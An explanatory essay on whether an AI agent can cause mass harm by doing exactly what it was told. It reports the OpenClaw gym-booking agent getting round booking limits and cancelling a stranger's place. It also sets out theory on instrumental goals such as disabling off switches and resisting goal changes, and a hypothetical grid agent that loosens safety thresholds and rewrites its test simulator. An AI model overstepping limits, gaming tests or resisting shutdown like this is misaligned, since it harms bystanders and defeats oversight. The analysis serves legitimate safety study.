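# Can an Autonomous AI Cause Mass Harm by Doing Exactly What It Was Told, and Should Autonomous AI Be Banned?

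## What the claim says and where it came from

An autonomous agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems, have long worried about what such an agent might do when it works properly. They claim that a capable system with a narrow goal can achieve it exactly as stated and, in doing so, destroy things people care about that were left out of the goal. They also claim that the potential damage grows as the system becomes more capable and as people become less able to supervise or stop it.

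A small case from August 2026 roughly fits this pattern. An Australian man whom the press calls Andrew asked OpenClaw to book his morning gym classes. OpenClaw is a program that connects an AI model to websites, calendars and accounts so that it can run errands. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent found a way round the gym's booking restrictions and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then brought up the waiting list for a class, where he was fourth. The booking software did not check whether users were cancelling their own reservations. The agent tested this by cancelling the first person's place on the list, and it told Andrew that he was now third. He asked it to put the stranger back, but it could not.

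Andrew had not told the agent to remove anybody, and he had not told it to leave other people alone either. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) wondered whether he should have asked for a class "without hacking anything or kicking anyone off of a waiting list". Nobody talks to a human assistant like that, because a human assistant supplies those conditions unasked. A request that names one or a few things to achieve and is silent on the rest is a narrow mandate, and nearly every request people make is one. (The story itself deserves some caution. It rests largely on Andrew's own account, and he works for a company that sells AI products, which made many readers suspicious.)

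### Four ways to do harm

Automated systems hurt people in several ways, and most of them have nothing to do with this claim.

The most familiar cause of harm is malfunction. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a day in 1980 when warning computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and it took people comparing one warning system with another to discover that there was no attack. In cases of misuse, the machine may work perfectly well for the wrong person. The paper's example is hijacking, in which a malicious outsider instructs someone else's agent to send out confidential information.

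A system might also pursue a goal that nobody gave it. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues make this the first of their twelve arguments in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025). They argue that an AI system would pose an existential threat if it replaced its assigned goal with one detrimental to humanity. They cite tests by Meinke and colleagues (2024) as instances of AI models changing their goals.

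The remaining case is perfect execution, in which the system achieves the stated goal as written and the harm comes from what the goal left out. No part of the system fails, no outsider subverts it, and its goal never changes. Better engineering reduces malfunctions and better security reduces misuse, but neither helps much when the fault is in the request.

An event is evidence for the claim only if it meets three conditions: the mandate was narrow, the system fulfilled it as written without breaking any instruction, and the harm resulted from that fulfilment. The third condition means that a system too weak to finish the task would not have caused the harm.

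Popular accounts tend to blur the condition about instructions. The Indian Express (2026) described a hypothetical agent told to book the cheapest flight, which might pick an unsafe airline, threaten an airline employee, or hack the booking system to get a free ticket. Only picking the unsafe airline is a clear example of doing exactly what it was told, because threats and hacking break explicit rules. Breaking those rules may be just as dangerous, but it is a different failure with a different remedy. Making an agent more obedient would address it, whereas an agent that does damage while respecting every stated limit needs a better goal or someone watching it.

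The gym case passes this test only in part. The mandate was narrow, and the stranger lost a place because the agent succeeded. But the agent got around the gym's limit on how far ahead members could book, which disqualifies the months of extra classes even though the gym, not Andrew, set the limit. The waiting list comes closer to passing, since apparently nobody had told the agent to leave other people's reservations alone. The reports differ, though, on what Andrew said. In Information Age, he asks whether the agent could move him up; in Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he asks it to do so. If he only asked a question, the agent did more than he requested.

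The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the country's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, connected the incident with specification gaming, its term for finding a shortcut or loophole that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with the user's intention. The term covers more than perfect execution of an instruction, because using a loophole can also mean breaking someone's rule. Niusha Shafiabady, who heads the IT discipline at Australian Catholic University, called the case a "textbook alignment failure" but told Information Age that the "real risk" was the fragile software, whose flaw the agent had merely found faster than a person would. Both diagnoses can be true, because secure software would have stopped this agent but left the request just as narrow.

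Mass harm means death, injury or serious loss for thousands of people or more, whether in one event or through the same automated decision repeated across many cases. One lost place in a gym queue falls far short of that. The threshold of thousands is a convention, and the argument does not depend on the exact number. Catastrophe means harm from which a whole society, or even all of humanity, could not recover. The distinction matters because evidence that a system has done mass harm is not yet evidence that one could cause a catastrophe.

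### From the bottle factory to King Midas

The idea predates most of the technology. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), lectured on it in December 1959. The published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), argued against the belief that machines produce only what people put into them and so must always remain under human command. His modest evidence was that programs that learned to play checkers could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, with tactics the programmers had not foreseen.

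Wiener then argued that to avert a disaster, people need both the power to change the machine's course and the knowledge, in time, that they should. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles but falls over because they send back no signals about where his limbs are. His industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Unsaleable bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

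Wiener noticed that folklore already contained examples of this problem. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives exactly that sum as compensation from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. Wiener worried most about a military example. Nobody can train a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may choose a strategy that wins on points but destroys the country. The points are a proxy objective, a measurable goal that only approximates what the designer wants.

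Wiener did not think a machine had to be smarter than people to cause this trouble. He expected the brain to remain better at some level of reasoning for a long time, but thought a machine's speed and literal-mindedness were enough. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) considered superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people in nearly every domain. He imagined a well-meaning team that makes a mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, so that its top goal is to manufacture paperclips. Without malice or malfunction, it turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

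Bostrom's paperclip maker is like Wiener's bottle factory, except that nobody can shut it down and it harms more than just its owner. Wiener was extrapolating from machines he could describe, while Bostrom's example depends on one that did not exist. Bostrom also held that the ethical problems of superintelligence are quite distinct from those of existing automation. A record of harm by ordinary automated systems therefore bears fairly directly on Wiener's version of the claim but only indirectly on Bostrom's.

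In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the standard way of building AI to the myth of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that, including his food, his drink and his family. In the standard method, people write down an objective and the machine optimises it. Russell thinks people cannot write down everything they want, so the method itself is unsafe, even when a careful team uses it, and becomes more so as the machines improve.

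### What counts as fully autonomous

How much harm a badly chosen goal does depends a good deal on whether a person can stop the system before it acts, and this is usually what people are arguing about when they argue over autonomy. In the plainest sense, a fully autonomous system acts without anyone setting limits, approving steps or being able to intervene. Researchers who grade autonomy draw the line elsewhere, partly because they are grading different things.

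Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, rank AI systems on five levels by how much the model controls what the program does. At the lowest level, the model produces text that has no influence on the program's next step. At the next three levels, it chooses between branches of the program, then which tool to use and with what inputs, then which step comes next and whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes new code and runs it. Their text defines "fully autonomous" more strictly than their table of levels does, reserving the term for systems that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". An agent confined to a sealed-off computer might therefore count as fully autonomous under the table but not under the text.

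*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, grades an agent's autonomy by the role left to the user. The user may be an operator who does the planning and calls on the agent for help, a collaborator who shares the work, a consultant who gives feedback but cannot take over, an approver who steps in only for consequential actions and obstacles, or an observer who can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. The essay treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a developer could require a highly capable agent to ask before every step, or let a program that can only use a calculator run unsupervised.

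Autonomy is harder to separate from capability in practice. The essay proposes measuring autonomy by setting an agent a task with no help, then adding human involvement until it reaches a pass mark. The less help it needs, the higher its autonomy level. An agent that never asks for anything but often fails would therefore rate as less autonomous than a competent one of the same design.

Adewumi and colleagues, at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, use three levels of autonomy from Zeigler's 1990 work. A system at the lowest level achieves the objectives people set, one at the middle level also adapts to changes in its environment, and one at the highest develops its own objectives. They call a system fully autonomous if it is at the highest level and has no responsible human oversight. Both groups oppose building fully autonomous AI, but they use the term for different systems.

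A programmer might ask a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent writes a fix, runs it, reads the error messages, tries again, and asks the programmer's permission before the fix goes into the product.

| Scale | What it grades | "Fully autonomous" means | Where the coding agent falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | How much of the program's course the model decides | The model creates and runs new code | Fully autonomous, by their table |
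| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | The role left to the user | The user can only watch or switch it off | Level 4 of 5, with the user as approver |
| Adewumi and colleagues | Whether the system adapts and sets its own objectives | It develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight | Level 2 of 3 |

If the agent no longer asks for permission and the programmer has no other way to steer the work, the agent moves to the top of the user-role scale, even though the model inside it is unchanged. It stays at level 2 on Adewumi and colleagues' scale because the programmer still chose the goal.

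Bostrom's paperclip maker, the best-known illustration of the danger, is not fully autonomous on the scale that Adewumi and colleagues use to argue against full autonomy, because its goal came from its programmers and it never adopted another. They seem to see this difficulty, since they concede that lethal autonomous weapons at level 2, below full autonomy, would be enough for an existential threat if they lacked responsible human oversight. When a system does exactly what it was told, the origin of its goal matters less than whether anyone can see what is happening and stop it in time, which was already Wiener's concern.

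By August 2026 some agents were working for long stretches with very little input from the people in charge of them. Axios reported that Anthropic's model Claude had made a major advance on a 167-year-old mathematical problem after going through 650 failed ideas, while the person overseeing the work contributed mostly encouragement, such as "keep going". A succession of OpenAI's agents also spent weeks exploiting the company's own testing systems without human direction. The mathematical work still falls short of the top of the user-role scale, if only because the overseer could send the agent messages.

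## The argument that a narrow goal pursued well destroys what it leaves out

The bottle factory and the paperclip maker are stories, and a good story can make a weak argument look strong. Without them, the argument comes down to four premises:

1. The goals people give to machines omit things that people value.
2. Those things compete with the goal for limited resources.
3. A stronger optimiser, meaning a system better at raising its score on the goal, takes more of those resources.
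4. Past some point, nobody can reverse the loss.

If all four are true, a capable enough system with an incomplete goal will do permanent damage by succeeding, unless somebody stops it.

Eduardo Levy Yeyati defends this view in Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025). He thinks HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a better guide to the danger than Skynet, the rebellious military network of the *Terminator* films, because HAL killed its crew by following the logic of its mission. He argues that debating whether AI might become conscious distracts from the more urgent problem of "AI doing exactly what we ask, at scale and without mercy". He compares optimisation to an engine and alignment (the effort to keep a system's goals and methods consistent with human values) to steering, and argues that a stronger engine without better steering only does more harm. He believes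 automated trading and YouTube's recommendations have already shown this.

But only some of his imagined cases support this point. A system told to solve climate change might calculate that the most efficient solution is to have fewer people, which would achieve the goal but destroy something it left out. A system told to eliminate poverty might redefine poverty out of existence, which would leave the poor as poor as before and the intended goal unmet. This is reward hacking, or scoring well on a measure in a way its designer did not intend. A stricter definition of poverty would prevent it, but even the strictest definition of climate change would not protect the people in the first case.

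### Why goals leave things out

Russell pointed out that people cannot write down everything they want. Much of what they could write down is also hard to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder and more expensive to measure, and well-being is extremely difficult to measure. The designers therefore include only revenue and engagement quality in the goal. Economists know the same problem from contracts, which cannot specify what should happen in every circumstance.

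An incomplete goal can also be profitable. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) describes an advanced AI system whose only goal is to increase one company's revenue. The system might be very valuable to the company for a time, even as it gathered power, ignored ethics, and obeyed only the laws that were still unprofitable to break. So developers may keep building such systems even if they know the goals are incomplete.

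In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that even a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily work out and respect what people had left unsaid. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a system could be highly intelligent and still have counting grains of sand as its only goal. The thesis is about what is possible and does not establish that the systems people actually build will have such goals, although Bostrom thinks simple goals would be easier to build in than human values.

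Once a measurable proxy has replaced the real goal, Goodhart's law applies: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The law doesn't specify how much damage to expect, so researchers have tried to make it more precise. They compare the true goal, the proxy and the discrepancy between them, and ask what happens to the true goal as a system selects for higher values of the proxy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a benign case, in which optimising the proxy keeps helping, from a weak case, in which it becomes useless, and a strong case, in which it does active harm. At the extreme, the expected value of the true goal falls without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) uses slightly different definitions and counts a case as weak if the true goal levels off below its maximum.

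Which of these happens depends largely on how often the proxy is wildly wrong. Suppose a system scores a million plans and picks the one with the highest score. That plan may have come top because it is excellent or because its score is too high. If the scoring errors follow a bell curve, enormous errors hardly ever occur, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak version of the law. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the distribution of the goal itself, enormous errors are much more common than enormous successes. Among the top-scoring plans, a higher score then tends to go with a worse result. A stronger optimiser searches further into that tail, so it is more exposed to the problem. The paper also warns that the usual tests before a system's release are far from sufficient, because they miss effects that appear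 only once the system is changing its surroundings.

### A worked example

In the statistical version, the proxy fails because of errors in the score. A proxy can also fail when the score is perfectly accurate, if raising the score uses up something else.

Suppose a town splits 10 units of money, spending *a* on roads and *b* on clean water, so *a* + *b* = 10. Its welfare is ln *a* + ln *b*, which means each extra unit spent on either adds less welfare than the one before. The town starts with *a* = 2. Its council tells an agent to raise *a* and says nothing about *b*.

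| Roads (*a*) | Water (*b*) | Welfare (ln *a* + ln *b*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | -0.01 |

(Zero has no special meaning on this scale, and only the differences matter.)

At first the agent does just what the council hoped. The town is short of roads and can spare some water, so welfare rises until the agent spends equally on both. Then welfare falls. By the time *a* reaches 8, the agent has quadrupled road spending and welfare is back where it started. The decline gets steeper as *a* grows. Moving a tenth of a unit from water to roads lowers welfare by about 0.0004 when *a* is 5, but by 0.68 when *a* is 9.8. As *b* approaches zero, welfare falls without limit.

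The agent has obeyed throughout, and its score has only risen. A council that reviewed its record at *a* = 5 would have seen the same steady improvement whether or not the agent was about to stop there, so early success is no evidence of safety. A less capable agent that ran out of ideas at *a* = 5 would have left the town at its best, so in this example a lack of ability protects people. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly proves that a flawed proxy can remain useful if the agent's designers limit its capabilities enough.

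Adding water to the goal does not necessarily help either. If the council tells the agent to maximise 1.1*a* + *b*, every unit it moves from water to roads still gains it a tenth of a point, so it will move them all. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a more realistic case, in which an agent runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. Its trainers have taught it to care about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Cheaper ingredients let it serve more meals, and under some weightings its best plan is to serve as many as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. The argument therefore also covers goals that include everything but give some things the wrong weight.

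### The general result

The town is a special case of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. In the model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, and the person's utility *U* increases with each of them. A state *s* is feasible if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is a constraint function. Because *C* also increases with each attribute, having more of one leaves less room for the others. Each attribute has a minimum value.

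The person can change the world only through a robot. The person gives the robot a proxy that depends on only some of the *L* attributes, and the robot raises the proxy for as long as it can. The proxy is the robot's only connection to what the person wants.

They first show that if this process ever settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little, use the room this frees to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the process would not have settled. They note that this may not be so bad, since the floor might be tolerable.

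Their main theorem says that, for any level of utility *u*, however low, optimising the proxy to the end leaves the person at *u* or below if an omitted attribute can fall low enough. This holds whichever attributes the person chose to include and whatever method the robot uses. They prove that the guarantee holds if and only if, for every *u*, the set of states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* is compact, which means closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

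The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. The town meets it if one measures roads and water by their logarithms, since the logarithm of *b* falls without limit as *b* approaches zero. If the town's welfare were simply *a* + *b*, it would be 10 whatever the agent did, because roads would fully make up for lost water. The theorem applies to people who need some of several different things and cannot live on a surplus of one. That seems true of people in general, so the condition is probably not a weak point in the argument.

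The floor is more open to dispute. If a law guaranteed the town at least 3 units for water and the agent could not get round it, *a* would stop at 7 and welfare at 3.04, which is better than where the town began. With a floor of 1, welfare would end at 2.20, a real loss but not ruin. The content recommender also has a floor if diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Its total utility is the sum of its four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. A perfect balance would give each attribute 5, for a total of 20. Putting everything into revenue and engagement quality gives those two about 7.07 each, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, true utility rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly, whichever pair of attributes the designers pick. But with a floor at zero, users would lose less than a third of the best possible total, because the theorem's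 "arbitrarily bad" outcome requires utility that can fall without limit.

The other condition open to dispute is that resources are shared. If the town paid for roads and water out of separate funds, and water kept its 8 units whatever happened to roads, raising *a* to 9.9 would lift welfare to 4.37. The agent could keep building roads indefinitely without hurting anybody. Many narrow tasks look more like this in practice. For example, an agent that sorts someone's photographs takes almost nothing from anything else they care about. People who make the argument have to explain why a capable agent would take more resources than its task came with.

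### Two remedies, and what they assume

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some remedies work in their model. One is to limit the robot's impact. If the robot must keep every omitted attribute at its starting level, and the person's proxy values the included attributes correctly given those levels, then any gain on the proxy is a real gain. In the town, water stays at 8. Since the town has already spent all its money, roads stay at 2, and the robot is harmless but useless. The remedy does more good where some resources are idle, or where the goal includes several things that the robot can trade against one another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is hard to stop a robot from affecting a large set of things that nobody has listed.

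The other remedy is to let people update the goal by checking the world at regular intervals and then keeping the proxy, replacing it or switching the robot off. This is not enough on its own, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of something valuable for a tiny gain in its score, and the best policy would then be to switch it off before it does anything. The remedy therefore also requires the assumption that the robot is efficient, meaning that it takes from the omitted attributes only what it can use to raise its score.

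A person with an efficient robot should ask for an increase in whichever attribute currently matters most. The paper measures this by sensitivity, which is how much utility a small increase in an attribute adds, divided by how much of the constraint it uses up. In the town, the sensitivities are 1/*a* for roads and 1/*b* for water. They start at 0.5 and 0.125, so "raise *a*" was the right instruction at first. The two are equal at *a* = 5, where the council should stop raising *a*.

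Whether the council can stop the agent in time depends on how fast the agent works. If the agent raises *a* by one between council meetings, the council sees it at 3, then 4, then 5, and calls a halt. If the agent raises *a* by seven, it is 9 by the first meeting and the town is already worse off than when it started. The proof therefore limits how quickly the agent may change the world relative to the time people take to react.

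The two remedies work best together. If the robot leaves everything else untouched and at each step trades only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive, the process converges on the best state the person could have. This result requires both sets of assumptions, and the paper acknowledges that each is difficult to put into practice. It also notes that the mathematics assumes the robot will not interfere with people's ability to change its goal.

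### Why an agent would take more and resist being stopped

The model does not explain why an agent would seek resources outside its task or why it might stop people from correcting it. The theory of instrumental goals is an attempt to explain both. An instrumental goal is something useful for almost any final goal, such as money or staying in operation.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers took special precautions. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) goes through the example step by step. The robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. If someone unplugs it, it wins no more games, so preventing that serves its goal. It would play better with more computing power, and with money for chess books and tutors, so it has reason to break into computers and rob banks.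 Nothing in its goal counts against theft or even murder. It would also resist being made to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

Scientific American published a more everyday version, in which a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. Survival does not need to be part of the goal in either example, because the machine cannot finish the job if someone has turned it off.

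The robot's resistance to checkers matters more for this argument than the bank robberies, because updating the goal is one of the two remedies, and an agent that reasons like Omohundro's robot treats the update as a threat to its current goal. Putting barriers in its way may not work. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, doubted that barriers to self-improvement would stop a sufficiently intelligent system, which would treat them as problems to solve. For example, if designers gave the system a revulsion against changing its own code, it might build another agent to do the computing it could not do itself.

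Whether an AI that behaves this way is doing exactly what it was told depends on its instructions. A coffee robot that disables its off switch is still within its instructions if nobody mentioned the switch, but it is disobeying them if its owner told it to leave the switch alone. Most accounts of instrumental goals do not distinguish these cases.

Bostrom thought "drive" was an unhelpful word for these tendencies because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, but most people do it because not doing it would get in the way of their other aims. He argued in his instrumental convergence thesis that certain aims would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed staying in operation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving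 one's own intelligence, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

An agent with a modest goal may still use a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make just 32 paperclips. Afterwards, it could use more resources to check, again and again, that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but if checking sacrifices nothing the agent values and it expects no more from any other action, it never has a reason to stop. But an agent that lost something it valued with each check, or whose designers had made it stop at "probably 32", would behave quite differently.

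Bostrom himself limits the argument. An agent may not find it worthwhile to acquire resources if it lacks the technology to do so easily, or if rivals have already taken them. An agent's conduct can also change with its circumstances. One that calculates the digits of pi might cooperate with people for as long as that produces more digits, then destroy them once it expects to produce more that way. If he is right, a long record of good behaviour while people are still useful to an agent gives little reassurance about how it will behave later. Critics dispute how far real AI systems would follow this kind of reasoning.

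In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) express part of the theory mathematically. They divide the universe into regions and give an agent a score that depends on the state of some of them. Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, that it can extract resources there without lasting loss, and that those resources would let it score higher elsewhere than it could without them. Then every optimal strategy involves taking resources from that region. This holds even if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than anything it could lose there. It also holds if other regions are richer, since the agent can take from both.

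In the simplest example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can permanently ruin a bit by burning it, which yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. It scores a point for every bit set to 1, except in a region to which it is indifferent. If the other regions have enough zeros left to flip, the best strategies burn every bit in that region, or all but one. If the agent gives that region some weight, it instead sets nearly all the bits there to 1 or burns them. People who lived in the region and liked the original pattern would lose it either way.

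This closes the gap that the separate road and water funds opened, but only for an agent that, like the model's, always finds the best strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no practical system can do this, and that their model cannot show under what conditions a more limited system would start to behave like the agent in the model. They also expect an agent to trade with people as long as trade gains it more than force would. The theorem therefore describes how an ideal optimiser would tend to act, but not how close to ideal a real agent must be before it tends to act the same way.

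### From waste to catastrophe

A town with splendid roads and no water is a disaster only for that town, because the agent in the example controls just 10 units of one town's money. To cause a catastrophe, an agent first needs reach, which it can get in two ways. People may give it reach by putting the same system in charge of a thousand towns or of what a billion users see. This has already happened with ordinary software and requires no unusual intelligence. An agent may also acquire reach for itself, because that would help it achieve its goal, but it would have to be able to take resources from people who are trying to keep them.

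Speed also matters, but only relative to how quickly people notice and respond. The Brookings essay argues that AI agents make decisions too fast for human oversight. That is true only of agents that don't have to wait for approval. A slow process can be just as dangerous if people cannot or do not correct it. AI Impacts describes two routes to an existential catastrophe. In one, a system far more capable than humanity destroys it rapidly. In the other, AI systems gradually accumulate power and resources until they control the future, without an obvious emergency at any point. AI Impacts considers the wider argument suggestive but not conclusive, since it depends on quantities such as how far the systems' goals differ from people's and how easily the systems could cause destruction.

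The theorem does not establish that the loss is irreversible. If the council discovers that *b* is down to 0.1, it can tell the agent to raise *b* instead, and in the model the town recovers completely. A real town could rebuild its waterworks, but it could not bring back anyone who had died of thirst. The bits that Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent burns are lost permanently, but only because the rules of their model make them so. Whether a real loss is permanent depends on what was lost. An agent can do something it cannot undo even when the stakes are low. For example, the agent that booked Andrew's gym classes could not put the stranger back on the waiting list.

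Finally, the argument requires that people fail to stop the system. The most dramatic case is an agent that resists shutdown, but people may also fail to notice the damage, as the owner of Wiener's bottle factory did, or notice it and find that they can no longer do without the machine. If the town's agent also ran the hospital and the power station, the council might hesitate to switch it off even if the taps were running dry.

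## A 2026 proof about fixed goals and very capable agents

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to goals that leave something out entirely. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a paper from March 2026, Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy consider goals of any kind and ask how much information about human preferences a goal must contain before a very capable agent can safely pursue it. They prove that it must contain at least a certain number of bits. They also argue that in realistic settings this number is far larger than any designer could supply, though this argument is much more open to doubt than the proof.

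### Two kinds of ignorance

In the model, a designer gives a goal to an agent, which acts in an environment. The agent chooses a policy, which is a plan for how to act in every situation. The environment turns the policy into an outcome, which is everything that then happens. The designer's true reward scores each outcome between -1 and 1. The agent never sees this score and has a proxy reward instead. It knows exactly how the environment responds to each policy, so it picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

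Both rewards are outcome-based objectives ("consequentialist" in the paper), which depend only on results and not on the actions that led to them. A developer who trains an AI to imitate people scores its actions instead, so the theorems do not cover that case. Outcome-based objectives are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. But an agent that is free to use any method may use one the designer would have forbidden.

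The proxy might be code, a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, or something derived from a written constitution. Its errors can be subtle. People value some things for their own sake and others only because they lead to those things, and a reward often mixes the two. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which even a slight mix-up leads to severe misalignment when an agent optimises the reward.

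The 2026 paper defines catastrophe by comparing two agents. The first knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, would fall over and lie on the floor, leaving the world much as it was. The best average result such an agent can achieve is called the contemporary value. The second agent knows everything about the world, but its reward is unrelated to what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot with such a reward would rearrange the world to suit it, perhaps beyond recognition. The best average result here is called the primordial value, which, according to the paper, is probably close to zero and well below the contemporary value. Performance is catastrophic if the average true reward falls below a threshold set between these two values.

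Since the threshold can sit almost anywhere in that gap, someone could place it near the top and count a small loss as a catastrophe. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves people worse off than no robot would, but that is hardly a catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) therefore introduce degrees in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They measure how far performance has dropped from the value of deploying no agent towards the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to anyone's preferences. In a small grid world that they work out exactly, deploying no agent has a value of about 7.8 and the simple course of events has a value of 0, so an agent that achieved 3.9 would have lost half the value. Of the 7.8, about 4.1 comes from the good position that people have already reached and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make.

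They concede that people may not consider a path across a grid a catastrophe, so they turn to Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. Filling a world of a billion cells with blocks chosen at random from 440 kinds would destroy the player's city. A malicious agent could do worse, such as building a city of giant spiders for a player who is terrified of them. But the definition is meant for agents that are indifferent to what people want, and random blocks represent that indifference fairly well.

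### Why a safe goal might need so much information

The paper's main example is a coding agent that maintains the software running an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, the utility company keeps the grid it has now. If it acts at random, it may cause small problems, but an incompetent agent would struggle even to get a code change accepted. Now suppose that the agent is superintelligent, and that its proxy rewards it for having few outages and for passing regular simulation tests of performance and risk. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent reduces outages by loosening these thresholds. To keep passing the tests, it modifies the simulator, much as agents in a benchmark called ImpossibleBench modified the tests they were supposed to pass. The company then has very few outages, but the grid is at serious risk of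 a catastrophic blackout.

Changing the thresholds was perfect execution, because it did reduce the number of outages and nobody had told the agent not to. Rewriting the simulator, however, was reward hacking, because the tests no longer measured what the company wanted to know. The company could forbid both tricks in a sentence. The paper accepts that designers can usually patch a particular failure once they have identified it, but argues that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance.

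Theorem 1 quantifies this difficulty, as a simple case shows. Suppose all possible outcomes are sorted at random into 1,000 lists, and only the outcomes on one list will be possible. The designer has to settle the proxy before finding out which list it is. The agent then learns which list it is and picks the outcome on it with the highest proxy reward. So the proxy has to rank a good outcome first on every list, even though only one list will matter. Doing this for a single list takes some information about the true reward. If the outcomes on one list reveal nothing about those on another, the designer needs 1,000 times as much information.

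The general result is:

*I*(*r*; *r̂*) ≥ (1/*α*) × *D*(*T* ‖ *B*)

The left-hand side is the information, in bits, that the proxy *r̂* carries about the true reward *r*. A designer who conveys the goal in a fixed-length message, whether code, ratings or prose, needs at least that many bits.

The *α* on the right-hand side is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the probability that a capable agent trying to bring it about would succeed, averaged over the possible environments. The factor 1/*α* corresponds to the number of lists and is roughly the number of safe outcomes that a sufficient contingency plan would have to include.

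*D*(*T* ‖ *B*) is the price per list. *T* is the threshold for catastrophe, and *B*, the baseline term, is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward that an agent with an arbitrary goal would obtain. The divergence between them is:

*D*(*T* ‖ *B*) = *T* log₂(*T*/*B*) + (1 − *T*) log₂((1 − *T*)/(1 − *B*))

It grows without limit as *B* approaches zero, because good outcomes are then so rare that finding one takes a lot of guidance.

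### How large the number is

The paper does not put numbers into the formula, so these figures are only illustrations. Let *T* be 0.5 and *B* be 0.01. If every outcome is worth either 1 or 0, this value of *B* means that about one outcome in 2,700 is good. The divergence is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. With an attainability of one in a million, the proxy must carry at least 2.33 million bits, or 0.29 megabytes. That is less than a typical phone photograph, and a designer could easily supply it.

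Being stricter about catastrophe makes little difference, since raising *T* to 0.9 increases the divergence only to about 5.5 bits. The bound depends much more on how rare good outcomes are and how hard it is to attain any particular one:

| Share of outcomes that are good | Divergence (*T* = 0.5) | Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,700 | 2.33 bits | 1 in a million | 0.29 megabytes |
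| 1 in 2,700 | 2.33 bits | 1 in a trillion | 0.29 terabytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 9.5 bits | 1 in a million | 1.2 megabytes |
| 1 in 2 to the power of 1,000,000 | 250,000 bits | 1 in a million | 31 gigabytes |

(A small bound does not show that a goal is easy to specify. It is a minimum, and the real requirement could be far larger.)

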